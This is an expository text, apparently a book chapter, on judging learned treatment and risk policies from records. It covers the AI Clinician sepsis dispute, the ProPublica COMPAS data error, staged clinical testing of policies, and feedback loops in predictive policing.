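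The researchers were right that the no-drug result doesn't prove the new policy's score is too high. The two policies keep different patients, so the bias could differ between them. But in 2018 they had calculated the no-drug score "for comparison", and in their reply they maintained that it can't be compared with the other scores. If the estimator can't rank a plainly bad policy below normal practice, its ranking of a promising one needs independent support.

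Komorowski and colleagues offered some support by counting how often doctors had taken the recommended action. Doctors had taken it more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, so most of the advice had some precedent, but the action was rarer in the other 237.

It also describes single steps, while the estimator requires whole trajectories. The average stay lasted about 14 steps. If doctors had taken the recommended action half the time at every step, and the matches were independent, about one stay in 16,000 would match throughout, but the MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 stays. Real matches cluster, because a stable patient may need the same treatment for days. This makes full matches more common, but the patients who match throughout are then likely to be the stable ones. Spear and colleagues' balance checks on similarly structured sepsis records also suggest that weighting stops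 helping after a few steps.

### What the critics got wrong

Jeter and colleagues asked for the code on 31 October 2018. By the time a link arrived on 4 February 2019, they had built their own version. They used 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the stays into one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients died, compared with about 22% in the original researchers' data.

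This was a different model of a much sicker group, as Komorowski and colleagues objected, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the original policy. Selecting only patients who received the drug also removed an important part of the problem, because doctors must decide whether to start it at all, and the data had no patients for whom they decided against it.

The critics illustrated their version with one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the policy advised no treatment. The original researchers replied that one patient proves nothing. They also noticed that the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours and barely raised the dose, which suggests unusual circumstances that the record omits.

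Another criticism came from using the wrong denominator. Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of patients in the second database had sepsis, which they called absurd. Komorowski and colleagues couldn't see where the figure came from and gave a rate of about 10.4%, or 107,450 patients with sepsis out of 1,030,013. The critics had left out the 901,383 patients who had received no antibiotics or had no sample tested for infection. This removed most of the patients without sepsis and left a denominator of 128,630, which gives 83.5%.

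Several other points deserve different verdicts:

| Criticism | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour steps hide rapid changes in blood pressure | The steps are coarse, but shorter ones would have less data | The authors largely concede the point |
| The reward ignores blood pressure and counts only survival | Survival matters most to patients, and improving short-term readings can worsen it | A reasonable disagreement |
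| The policy could give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure | Starting early at a low dose may help, though the model may have learned some wrong decisions | Unresolved |
| Deaths were lowest when doses matched the policy's advice, but patients who got other doses may have been sicker | The graph has "inherent limitations" | The criticism stands |

The last row concerns one of the original paper's main findings. The researchers averaged the gap between the actual and recommended dose over each stay. As they acknowledged in the reply, a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match. They supplied a new graph using total differences, but it doesn't rule out that sicker patients received more unusual doses.

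Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that their work was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients. In 2018 they had already called for trials. But the original abstract claimed that the policy's value was reliably higher than the doctors'. The dispute leaves that claim without adequate support, though it does not show that the policy would harm patients.

### Inspecting the policy's strangest advice

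Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, used the published code to rebuild the AI Clinician on 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III. The code differed slightly from the AI Clinician paper. It used 47 facts instead of 48, and covered 28 hours before the onset of sepsis and 52 hours after, instead of 24 before and 48 after.

Their method looks for recommendations that ought to surprise a doctor:

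1. find states where the policy advises much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, or patients for whom the model predicts a much better outcome than they had;
2. simulate what the model expects to happen to such a patient under the policy;
3. compare the simulation with the patient's actual readings and clinical notes;
4. test any suspicion on the whole dataset.

In 15 states, doctors had taken the action the policy recommended no more than 1% of the time. One of these states occurred 632 times in the training data. Its patients had mostly normal readings, and doctors most often gave them no vasopressors and 30 ml of fluid, barely enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressors, a combination doctors had given only six times.

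All six of those patients survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 died, or about 8%. The model therefore recommended the rare treatment. But even if the rare treatment doubled the death rate, all six patients would survive about 35% of the time. The original researchers had required at least five examples to prevent reckless advice, but six examples out of 632 were enough to meet that requirement.

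The team, which included a doctor, then read the notes of a woman who had been in this state. She was recovering well after heart bypass surgery, and staff were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. The policy would have restarted both fluids and vasopressors, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of five simulations, the model predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs and monitor her for a while before she left.

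Another patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. He died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations, he was alive after 90 days under a policy that could adjust only his fluids and vasopressors.

Ji and colleagues had deliberately chosen extreme cases, so they checked whether the same faults appeared elsewhere. They examined the 100 states where doctors had taken the policy's recommended action least often. Doctors had taken that action an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common action. The most common action included no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87 and large doses of them in 49.

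Those 100 states account for 26.2% of the training data. This makes the 513 states less reassuring, because counting states gives rare and common ones equal weight. The original researchers wrote that the policy chose an action with reasonable precedent "over 2/3 of the time", but they had calculated the fraction of states, not of time. The rebuilt model's states may differ somewhat from the original's, so the two counts can't be combined exactly.

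### Why the model sent patients home early

The early discharges came mainly from how the original researchers prepared the data. They cut off every stay after 20 steps, or 80 hours, even if the patient was still in intensive care. They then added an artificial final step in which the patient moved straight to "survived" or "died", depending on what happened by day 90. Ji and colleagues call this *censoring with terminal rewards*.

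In the model, what happens next depends only on the patient's present state and treatment, not on how long the stay has lasted. The model therefore spread the artificial endings over the whole stay, although they happened only at step 20.

Suppose 100 patients remain in the same state for all 20 steps. Their records contain 2,000 steps and 100 endings, so the model estimates a 5% chance that a stay ends at each step. It therefore predicts that about 40% of such stays end within ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰), although none did.

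A model can match the average length of stay while getting the individual lengths wrong. If a stay has a 5% chance of ending at each step, the average is 20 steps, the same as in the records. Komorowski and colleagues had relied on averages to answer doubts about their model. They simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy and got an average length of 14.51 steps (14.42 in the data) and a death rate of 22.47% (22.5% in the data). When Ji and colleagues plotted all the lengths, they found far too many short stays in the simulation. The comparison of averages also tested only the doctors' policy, so it couldn't show whether the model was right about treatments doctors seldom gave.

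The model was especially wrong about vasopressors at the end of a stay:

| Stays in which the patient survived | On vasopressors at the end | On a large dose at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stays that ended in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Recorded stays cut off after 20 steps | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated stays under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The cut-off explains only part of this, since even in the stays it ended, patients were seldom on vasopressors. The four-hour time steps may also have contributed. The model recorded the highest dose in each step, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step would appear to have left while still on it. The policy then often chose treatments aimed at this pattern, even though it was rare in the data.

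These findings come from the original researchers' own design, so they can't be dismissed because the critics used a different model. They show that some of the policy's advice depended on six patients or on an artificial ending, which gives a developer specific problems to fix. They don't measure how many patients the policy would help or harm.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) later changed parts of the design in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. They used nine actions instead of 25, so that each would have more examples, and had their policies choose an action every hour. The policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave these patients the drugs only about 40% of the time. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the doctors were wrong. Families often decide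 with doctors to stop intensive treatment, and the data did not include those decisions. Such an omission can matter a lot, as the case of the man with the lung tumour shows.

### ProPublica's COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial questionnaire and scoring program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated its use in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed this. ProPublica published its data, which became one of the most widely used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness.

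ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014, and searched court records for new arrests up to 1 April 2016. They wanted to know who had reoffended within two years, so they removed people with less than two years of information, which left 7,214.

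The file did not match that description. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the problem by plotting how many people COMPAS had scored each week. The file contained 998 people scored after 1 April 2014, too late to have been followed for two years, and all of them had reoffended.

ProPublica kept people if it could follow them for two years or if they had reoffended within two years. This rule overstates reoffending among people scored too recently to be followed for two years. If 100 people were scored in October 2014 and 30 of them were arrested by April 2016, the rule would keep those 30 and drop the other 70, so the whole group would appear to have reoffended. The rule can seem reasonable because someone arrested after six months has already reoffended within two years.

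The mistake is obvious when the data are broken down by quarter. In every quarter up to March 2014, between 35% and 38% of the people in the file had reoffended. The figure was 99% in the next quarter and 100% after that.

Barenstein removed the 998 people and repeated ProPublica's main calculations. "Higher risk" here means a medium or high score.

| Measure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
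|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Scored low risk, among those who reoffended | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 61% | 52% |
| Did not reoffend, among those scored low risk | 69% | 76% |

He also checked the new rate in two other ways. Some people had spent time in jail, so even a cut-off of 1 April may be too late to give everyone two years out of jail. Moving the cut-off to 15 January changed the rate only from 36.2% to 36.3%. A survival analysis, which allows for different lengths of follow-up, gave 34% for the full set of defendants.

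### Which conclusions changed

The error added only people who had reoffended, so it could not affect ProPublica's best-known finding, which concerns defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, COMPAS had scored 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

The rate of the opposite mistake, giving a low score to someone who reoffended, also stayed much the same. ProPublica reported that 48% of white defendants who reoffended had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. The 998 extra reoffenders could have changed these rates, but 62% of them had been scored as higher risk, close to the 63% among the other reoffenders.

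The correction does lower the share of people scored higher risk who went on to reoffend, from the 61% ProPublica reported to 52%. The rate falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. Northpointe based its defence on measures of this kind, so the error affected its figures too.

ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, criminal history, later offences and other facts, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score. Of the 6,172 people included, 2,809 (45.5%) had reoffended, which suggests that the regression data used the same faulty two-year rule. This finding needs a separate check, because corrected error rates can't show what the regression would find on corrected data. ProPublica's analysis of the time to each new arrest did not need a two-year rule, so this mistake should not affect it.

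Barenstein thinks the error may have limited practical importance, partly because Northpointe probably did not make the same error when it built COMPAS. It matters more for anyone who trains a model on the file, because the model would overestimate the average risk by about nine percentage points. If the screening date were an input, the model could also learn that everyone scored in late 2014 reoffends. Even the corrected file counts only people the police arrested, so it is an imperfect record of who committed a crime.

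### Access, replication and fair reply

Much of the argument over the AI Clinician came from a three-month delay in sharing code. Jeter and colleagues had to guess at the design, and both sides then spent pages on differences between the two versions. Ji and colleagues, who had the code, found the artificial endings. ProPublica's error came to light because the journalists had published their data. An auditor shouldn't count its discovery against them, or assume that a dataset nobody else can see has fewer mistakes.

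To find a mistake in how someone selected the cases in a published file, a critic has to compare the file with the records it came from, not just reanalyse it. Northpointe's researchers and three other critics of ProPublica analysed the faulty file in 2016 without noticing the extra people. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues rebuilt the data from ProPublica's original database in 2018 and may have avoided the error, but they did not report it.

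It also helps to change one thing at a time. ProPublica had dropped 756 people for no clear reason, and Barenstein left them out too, so that any difference in his results would come from the two-year rule alone. Jeter and colleagues changed the patients and the time steps together, so it was impossible to tell which change had produced a given result.

A fair critic keeps flaws in the evidence separate from accusations about motives. Jeter and colleagues accused studies like this one of eroding public trust, and the original researchers objected to the tone. The original researchers also listed their competing interests, including one author's job at Philips, which had supplied the second database. They asked all parties to do the same, but the critique has no such list.

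Researchers whose study is criticised should answer the strongest point with new evidence where they can. Komorowski and colleagues could have reported the effective sample size and how ill the patients were who carried most of the weight in their policy's score. If those patients had been as ill as the rest, and numerous enough, the no-drug result would have been much less worrying. If those patients had been few or unusually healthy, the researchers would have had good reason to withdraw their claim that the policy did better than doctors.

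## Testing the policy in use

Old records could not settle the argument over the AI Clinician, because no doctor had treated patients on its advice. Somebody has to use a policy to find out what it does, but a developer can limit the danger by introducing it in stages. First, the software makes recommendations that the decision-makers don't see. It then gives them advice they may reject. Next, a randomised trial compares results with and without the advice. If the results are good, more sites adopt the policy, with monitoring for harm.

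Before each stage, the developer should write down what result would end it and who has the authority to end it. Otherwise, a team that has spent two years on a policy is likely to find reasons to continue.

### Running silently

In silent running, the policy receives live data and the software stores its recommendations, but staff don't see them. This tests whether the policy can work with the data available at the moment of decision. For example, an archive may list a blood test result at 08:00, when the nurse drew the sample, even though the laboratory didn't report it until 09:10. A policy trained on that archive needs the result as an input at 08:00, before it is available in live use.

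Running the policy silently also shows whether new cases resemble the old ones. The OVISS policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients in the external records. A drop to 60% among new patients would mean that either the patients or the data feed had changed.

A hospital might end this stage if a necessary reading is missing or out of date in more than 2% of decisions, or if the policy ever recommends more than the maximum safe dose. The stage can't show whether the advice would help, because patients still get the usual treatment. *Transforming sepsis management* also raises an ethical problem with this stage. The software may detect a danger the ward has missed, and patients may not have agreed to let a hospital withhold such a warning. The hospital should decide in advance who checks the recommendations and when that person must alert the ward.

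### When people may reject the advice

Once staff can see the recommendations, the test measures the combined effect of the policy and how staff respond to it. Staff follow some recommendations, ignore some and change others, so patients receive a mix of the policy's choices and the staff's own.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt a version of the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four past patients. Each clinician decided the first case without advice and the other three with it. The researchers chose moments when the policy's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done.

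Clinicians who saw the recommendation chose the recommended combination of fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who hadn't seen it. Each version of the test had 24 decisions, so the gap is about two decisions and could easily be chance. Explaining a recommendation made clinicians rate it as more useful but didn't make them agree with it more often.

The advice never influenced seven of the clinicians. Three either followed each recommendation completely or overrode it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve looked for a compromise between the advice and their own judgment. One, for example, didn't object to a small dose of a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours.

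This bargaining makes an offline estimate harder to use. In 36 of the 72 decisions made with advice, clinicians departed from what a majority of senior doctors chose without it. Only six of those 36 decisions fully matched the policy. The other 30 were neither usual practice nor the policy's recommendation, so an estimate that assumes doctors follow the policy exactly would not describe them.

The clinicians were judging simulated cases chosen for disagreement. Doctors accepted far more advice in two recent trials of insulin dosing, described below, adopting 90.2% and 98.9% of the recommendations. Such high rates may mean that the advice was good, or that busy doctors approved it without much thought. A hospital can investigate by giving staff old cases with some deliberately wrong advice and counting the errors they catch. It might end the advice stage if staff miss more than 10% of the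 planted errors, or if reviewers judge more than 1% of the recommendations accepted for real patients to be unsafe.

Rejected advice can also reveal a hidden confounder. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs. If doctors often override a policy after a scan, the scan result probably belongs in the record.

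### Three small trials

Frost and colleagues found three human trials among 50 studies, but the trials were too small to show that a policy improves on good ordinary care.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an insulin policy on records of 12,981 hospital patients and tested it in stages. They first compared its doses for 40 past patients with those of 15 doctors, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The policy's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Specialists then judged its advice at the bedside of 20 patients. After that, 16 patients in a trial received doses based on its advice.

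*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a policy for implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. Approved devices keep the strength of the pulses fixed, while the policy adjusted it in response to brain signals. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that recommends pelvic exercises and drinking habits to men who leak urine after prostate surgery.

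| Policy | People and duration | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin doses | 16 patients, 5 days | The same patients on the first day | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Brain stimulation | 4 patients, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes | Sessions at a fixed strength | 20–55% less stimulation energy, with no significant difference on most measures of symptoms |
| Incontinence app | 16 men, 3 months | The same men beforehand | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

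The insulin and incontinence trials had no control group, and the patients in both might have improved anyway. The diabetes patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, and regular ward meals and daily attention could have helped. Incontinence after this surgery typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so some men would probably have recovered during a three-month study. Fan and colleagues describe their results as exploratory.

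Neither trial provided much evidence about rare harms. None of the 16 diabetes patients had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but even if the true risk were 17%, a group of 16 would have no episodes about 5% of the time.

The Parkinson's trial had a better comparison, because the researchers placed a session at fixed strength between any two sessions under the policy. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and four patients in short clinic sessions can't show how well the policy controls symptoms at home.

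Gao and colleagues also estimated the returns of six policies offline for each patient and compared the estimates with what happened in the clinic, a check that is rare in medical research. Their method, which used a learned simulator of the patient, generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. They retrained policies between monthly visits, so each visit supplied data about the policies' own decisions.

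### A randomised comparison

Random assignment makes groups similar on average, even on facts nobody recorded. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to receive either insulin doses set by software, which doctors reviewed each morning, or doses chosen by senior doctors with more than ten years' experience.

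Over five days, glucose stayed in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the senior doctors. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided beforehand to count the software as "noninferior" if it was no more than 6 points worse, so it passed. The trial doesn't show that the software was better, but it does show that senior doctors also get good results with ordinary care, which the earlier trial of 16 patients could not measure.

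Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, but the eight they rejected may have been the dangerous ones. The trial therefore supports supervised use for patients like these, who had no severe infections and were not having surgery. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* similarly concludes that AI advice is appropriate in sepsis care now, but that unsupervised use will require stronger evidence.

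If a treatment's effects wear off quickly, each patient can try both options in random order. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial that did this. A neural network controlling insulin kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established algorithm, and used a sixth of the computation.

Courts have run randomised tests too. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk gave the judge a pretrial risk score only if the case number was even. In preliminary results reported in 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The New York bail study had simulated large gains from a different tool, but in that simulation the tool decided whom to jail. When a judge decides, even an accurate score has little effect if the judge would have made the same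 decision without it.

The developer also has to choose whether to randomise individual patients or whole wards or hospitals. If patients are randomised individually, a doctor who sees advice about one patient may apply it to another who is supposed to receive ordinary care, which makes the two groups more alike. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but usually requires more patients.

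An independent committee should check the results at planned times and have the power to stop the trial. If the policy had no effect, a committee that checked five times and declared a difference whenever P fell below 0.05 would be wrong in about 14% of trials. A common rule is to stop early for benefit only if P is below 0.001, though the committee can act on weaker evidence of harm.

### Wider use

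None of the 75 people in the insulin software group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but the true risk could still have been almost 4%. Wider use can reveal rarer harms and show how the policy performs in new places and over longer periods, but it still needs a fair comparison.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of TREWS, a sepsis alarm, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. The review treats this as evidence that the alarm can save lives, but clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have responded faster to clear cases that were easier to treat.

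*An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* compares 97,559 stays in Lausanne University Hospital wards that used a sepsis programme with 25,851 stays in control wards that didn't. Deaths among patients whom the programme's algorithm identified as having sepsis fell only in the wards that used the programme. The control wards make this better evidence, but the programme also included a standard treatment pathway, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of the fall.

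Staff in those wards also recorded more sepsis diagnoses, which can distort later comparisons. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die. If staff start recording 50 milder cases as well, two of whom die, the death rate falls from 20% to about 15% even though no one's treatment has changed. The Lausanne researchers counted deaths among patients the algorithm identified, which may avoid this error. The error could still occur if the programme led staff to order more tests and the algorithm then found milder cases.

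Monitoring needs a numerical limit. Suppose 2% of patients had dangerously low blood sugar under the old policy, and the hospital treats 1,000 patients a month. It should expect about 20 cases a month, with a standard deviation of 4.4. It could return to the old policy after any month with more than 33 cases, which would seldom happen by chance if the rate were still 2%. Keeping a few wards on the old policy would help show whether a rise came from the new policy or from something else, such as a change in the kinds of patients. Any new version of the policy should start again with silent running.

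### How a policy shapes the next archive

Once a policy is in use, its decisions determine what later records contain. If a hospital gave vasopressin to nearly everyone, it would soon have few recent records of similar patients who did not receive it.

Predictive policing is the best-known example. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published crime-prediction algorithm to drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. The records came mostly from poorer neighbourhoods with few white residents, although survey data suggested that people used drugs across the whole city. The algorithm would have sent police back to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled. *FairSense* (2025) describes how police can then discover more crime where the model sends them, which leads it to predict more crime there.

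Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse the loop mathematically. To see how it works, suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with 50 recorded crimes each. Every day it sends one patrol to a district chosen at random, with probabilities in proportion to the recorded crimes. A patrol finds a crime on 60% of visits to North and 40% of visits to South. On average:

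1. The first 100 patrols divide equally and find 30 crimes in North and 20 in South.
2. The records now show 80 crimes in North and 70 in South, so North gets 53% of patrols.
3. The next 100 patrols find about 32 crimes in North and 19 in South, which raises North's share to 56%.

If patrols were proportional to the rates at which they find crime, North would get 60% of them. But North's share keeps rising, because it gets more patrols and each patrol there is more likely to find a crime.

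| Patrols so far (approximate) | Recorded crimes in North | Recorded crimes in South | North's share of the next patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 960 | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| 3,170 | 1,350 | 450 | 75% |
| 7,130 | 3,200 | 800 | 80% |

Eventually almost every patrol goes to North. The records can mislead even if patrols are equally likely to find crime in both districts. If North starts with 60 recorded crimes and South with 40, North's expected share of patrols stays at 60% rather than moving toward 50%.

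As a remedy, Ensign and Friedler filter the data that enters the model. The more often police visit a district, the less likely the software is to add a crime they discover there. With two districts, the probability of adding a crime discovered in one equals the other's share of patrols.

Suppose 67 of the next 100 patrols go to North and find 40 crimes, and the other 33 go to South and find 13. The correction keeps a third of the discoveries in North, about 13, and two thirds of those in South, about 9. The ratio is about 3 to 2, which matches the true rates of 60% and 40%. The correction uses the same idea as importance sampling and requires no change to the prediction software.

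The correction requires the city to know the probability of each patrol and to keep sending some patrols everywhere. It recovers only the rate at which patrols find crime, so if officers search people more readily in North, the corrected data will still make North look more criminal. The calculation above assumes that patrols don't deter crime.

Residents' crime reports depend less on where police go, so including them weakens the feedback loop. Ensign and Friedler found that these reports can't remove the loop entirely without the correction.

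### What to log from the first day

The mortgage record at the start had no entry for the probability of the decision. A lender that plans ahead can store a more useful record:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Facts available, with the time of each | Credit score 650, retrieved at 10:02 |
| Policy version | 2.3 |
| Estimated risk of default | 19% |
| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Probability of this recommendation | 0.95 |
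| Officer's decision | Grant |
| Reason for the override | Applicant will finish paying off her car next month |
| Outcome, with the date | No missed payments after 14 months |

The lender needs to record the software's recommendation and the loan officer's final decision in separate fields. It knows the exact probability that the software recommended a refusal, but not the probability that the officer would overrule it. With both fields, an analyst can measure the effect of giving the recommendation even when officers often reject it.

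The version number matters because two versions of a policy may treat the same applicant differently. The lender should keep a working copy of each version so that an auditor can rerun old cases. The lender should also record whether the officer opened the recommendation before deciding.

The software recommends a loan to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, so the probability that it recommends refusing one of them is 0.95. In medicine, random choices are easiest to justify between options that doctors consider equally good, such as two similar insulin doses. Fan and colleagues' app occasionally picks an alternative to the plan it rates highest, within set safety limits. If such an app logs the probability of every choice, an analyst can later use those choices to compare plans.

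Reasons for overrides are the hardest entries to collect well. If the form requires a long explanation, busy staff will often type just "clinical judgement". A short list of common reasons, with a line for anything else, is quicker to complete, and the developer can add any unlisted reason that keeps appearing.
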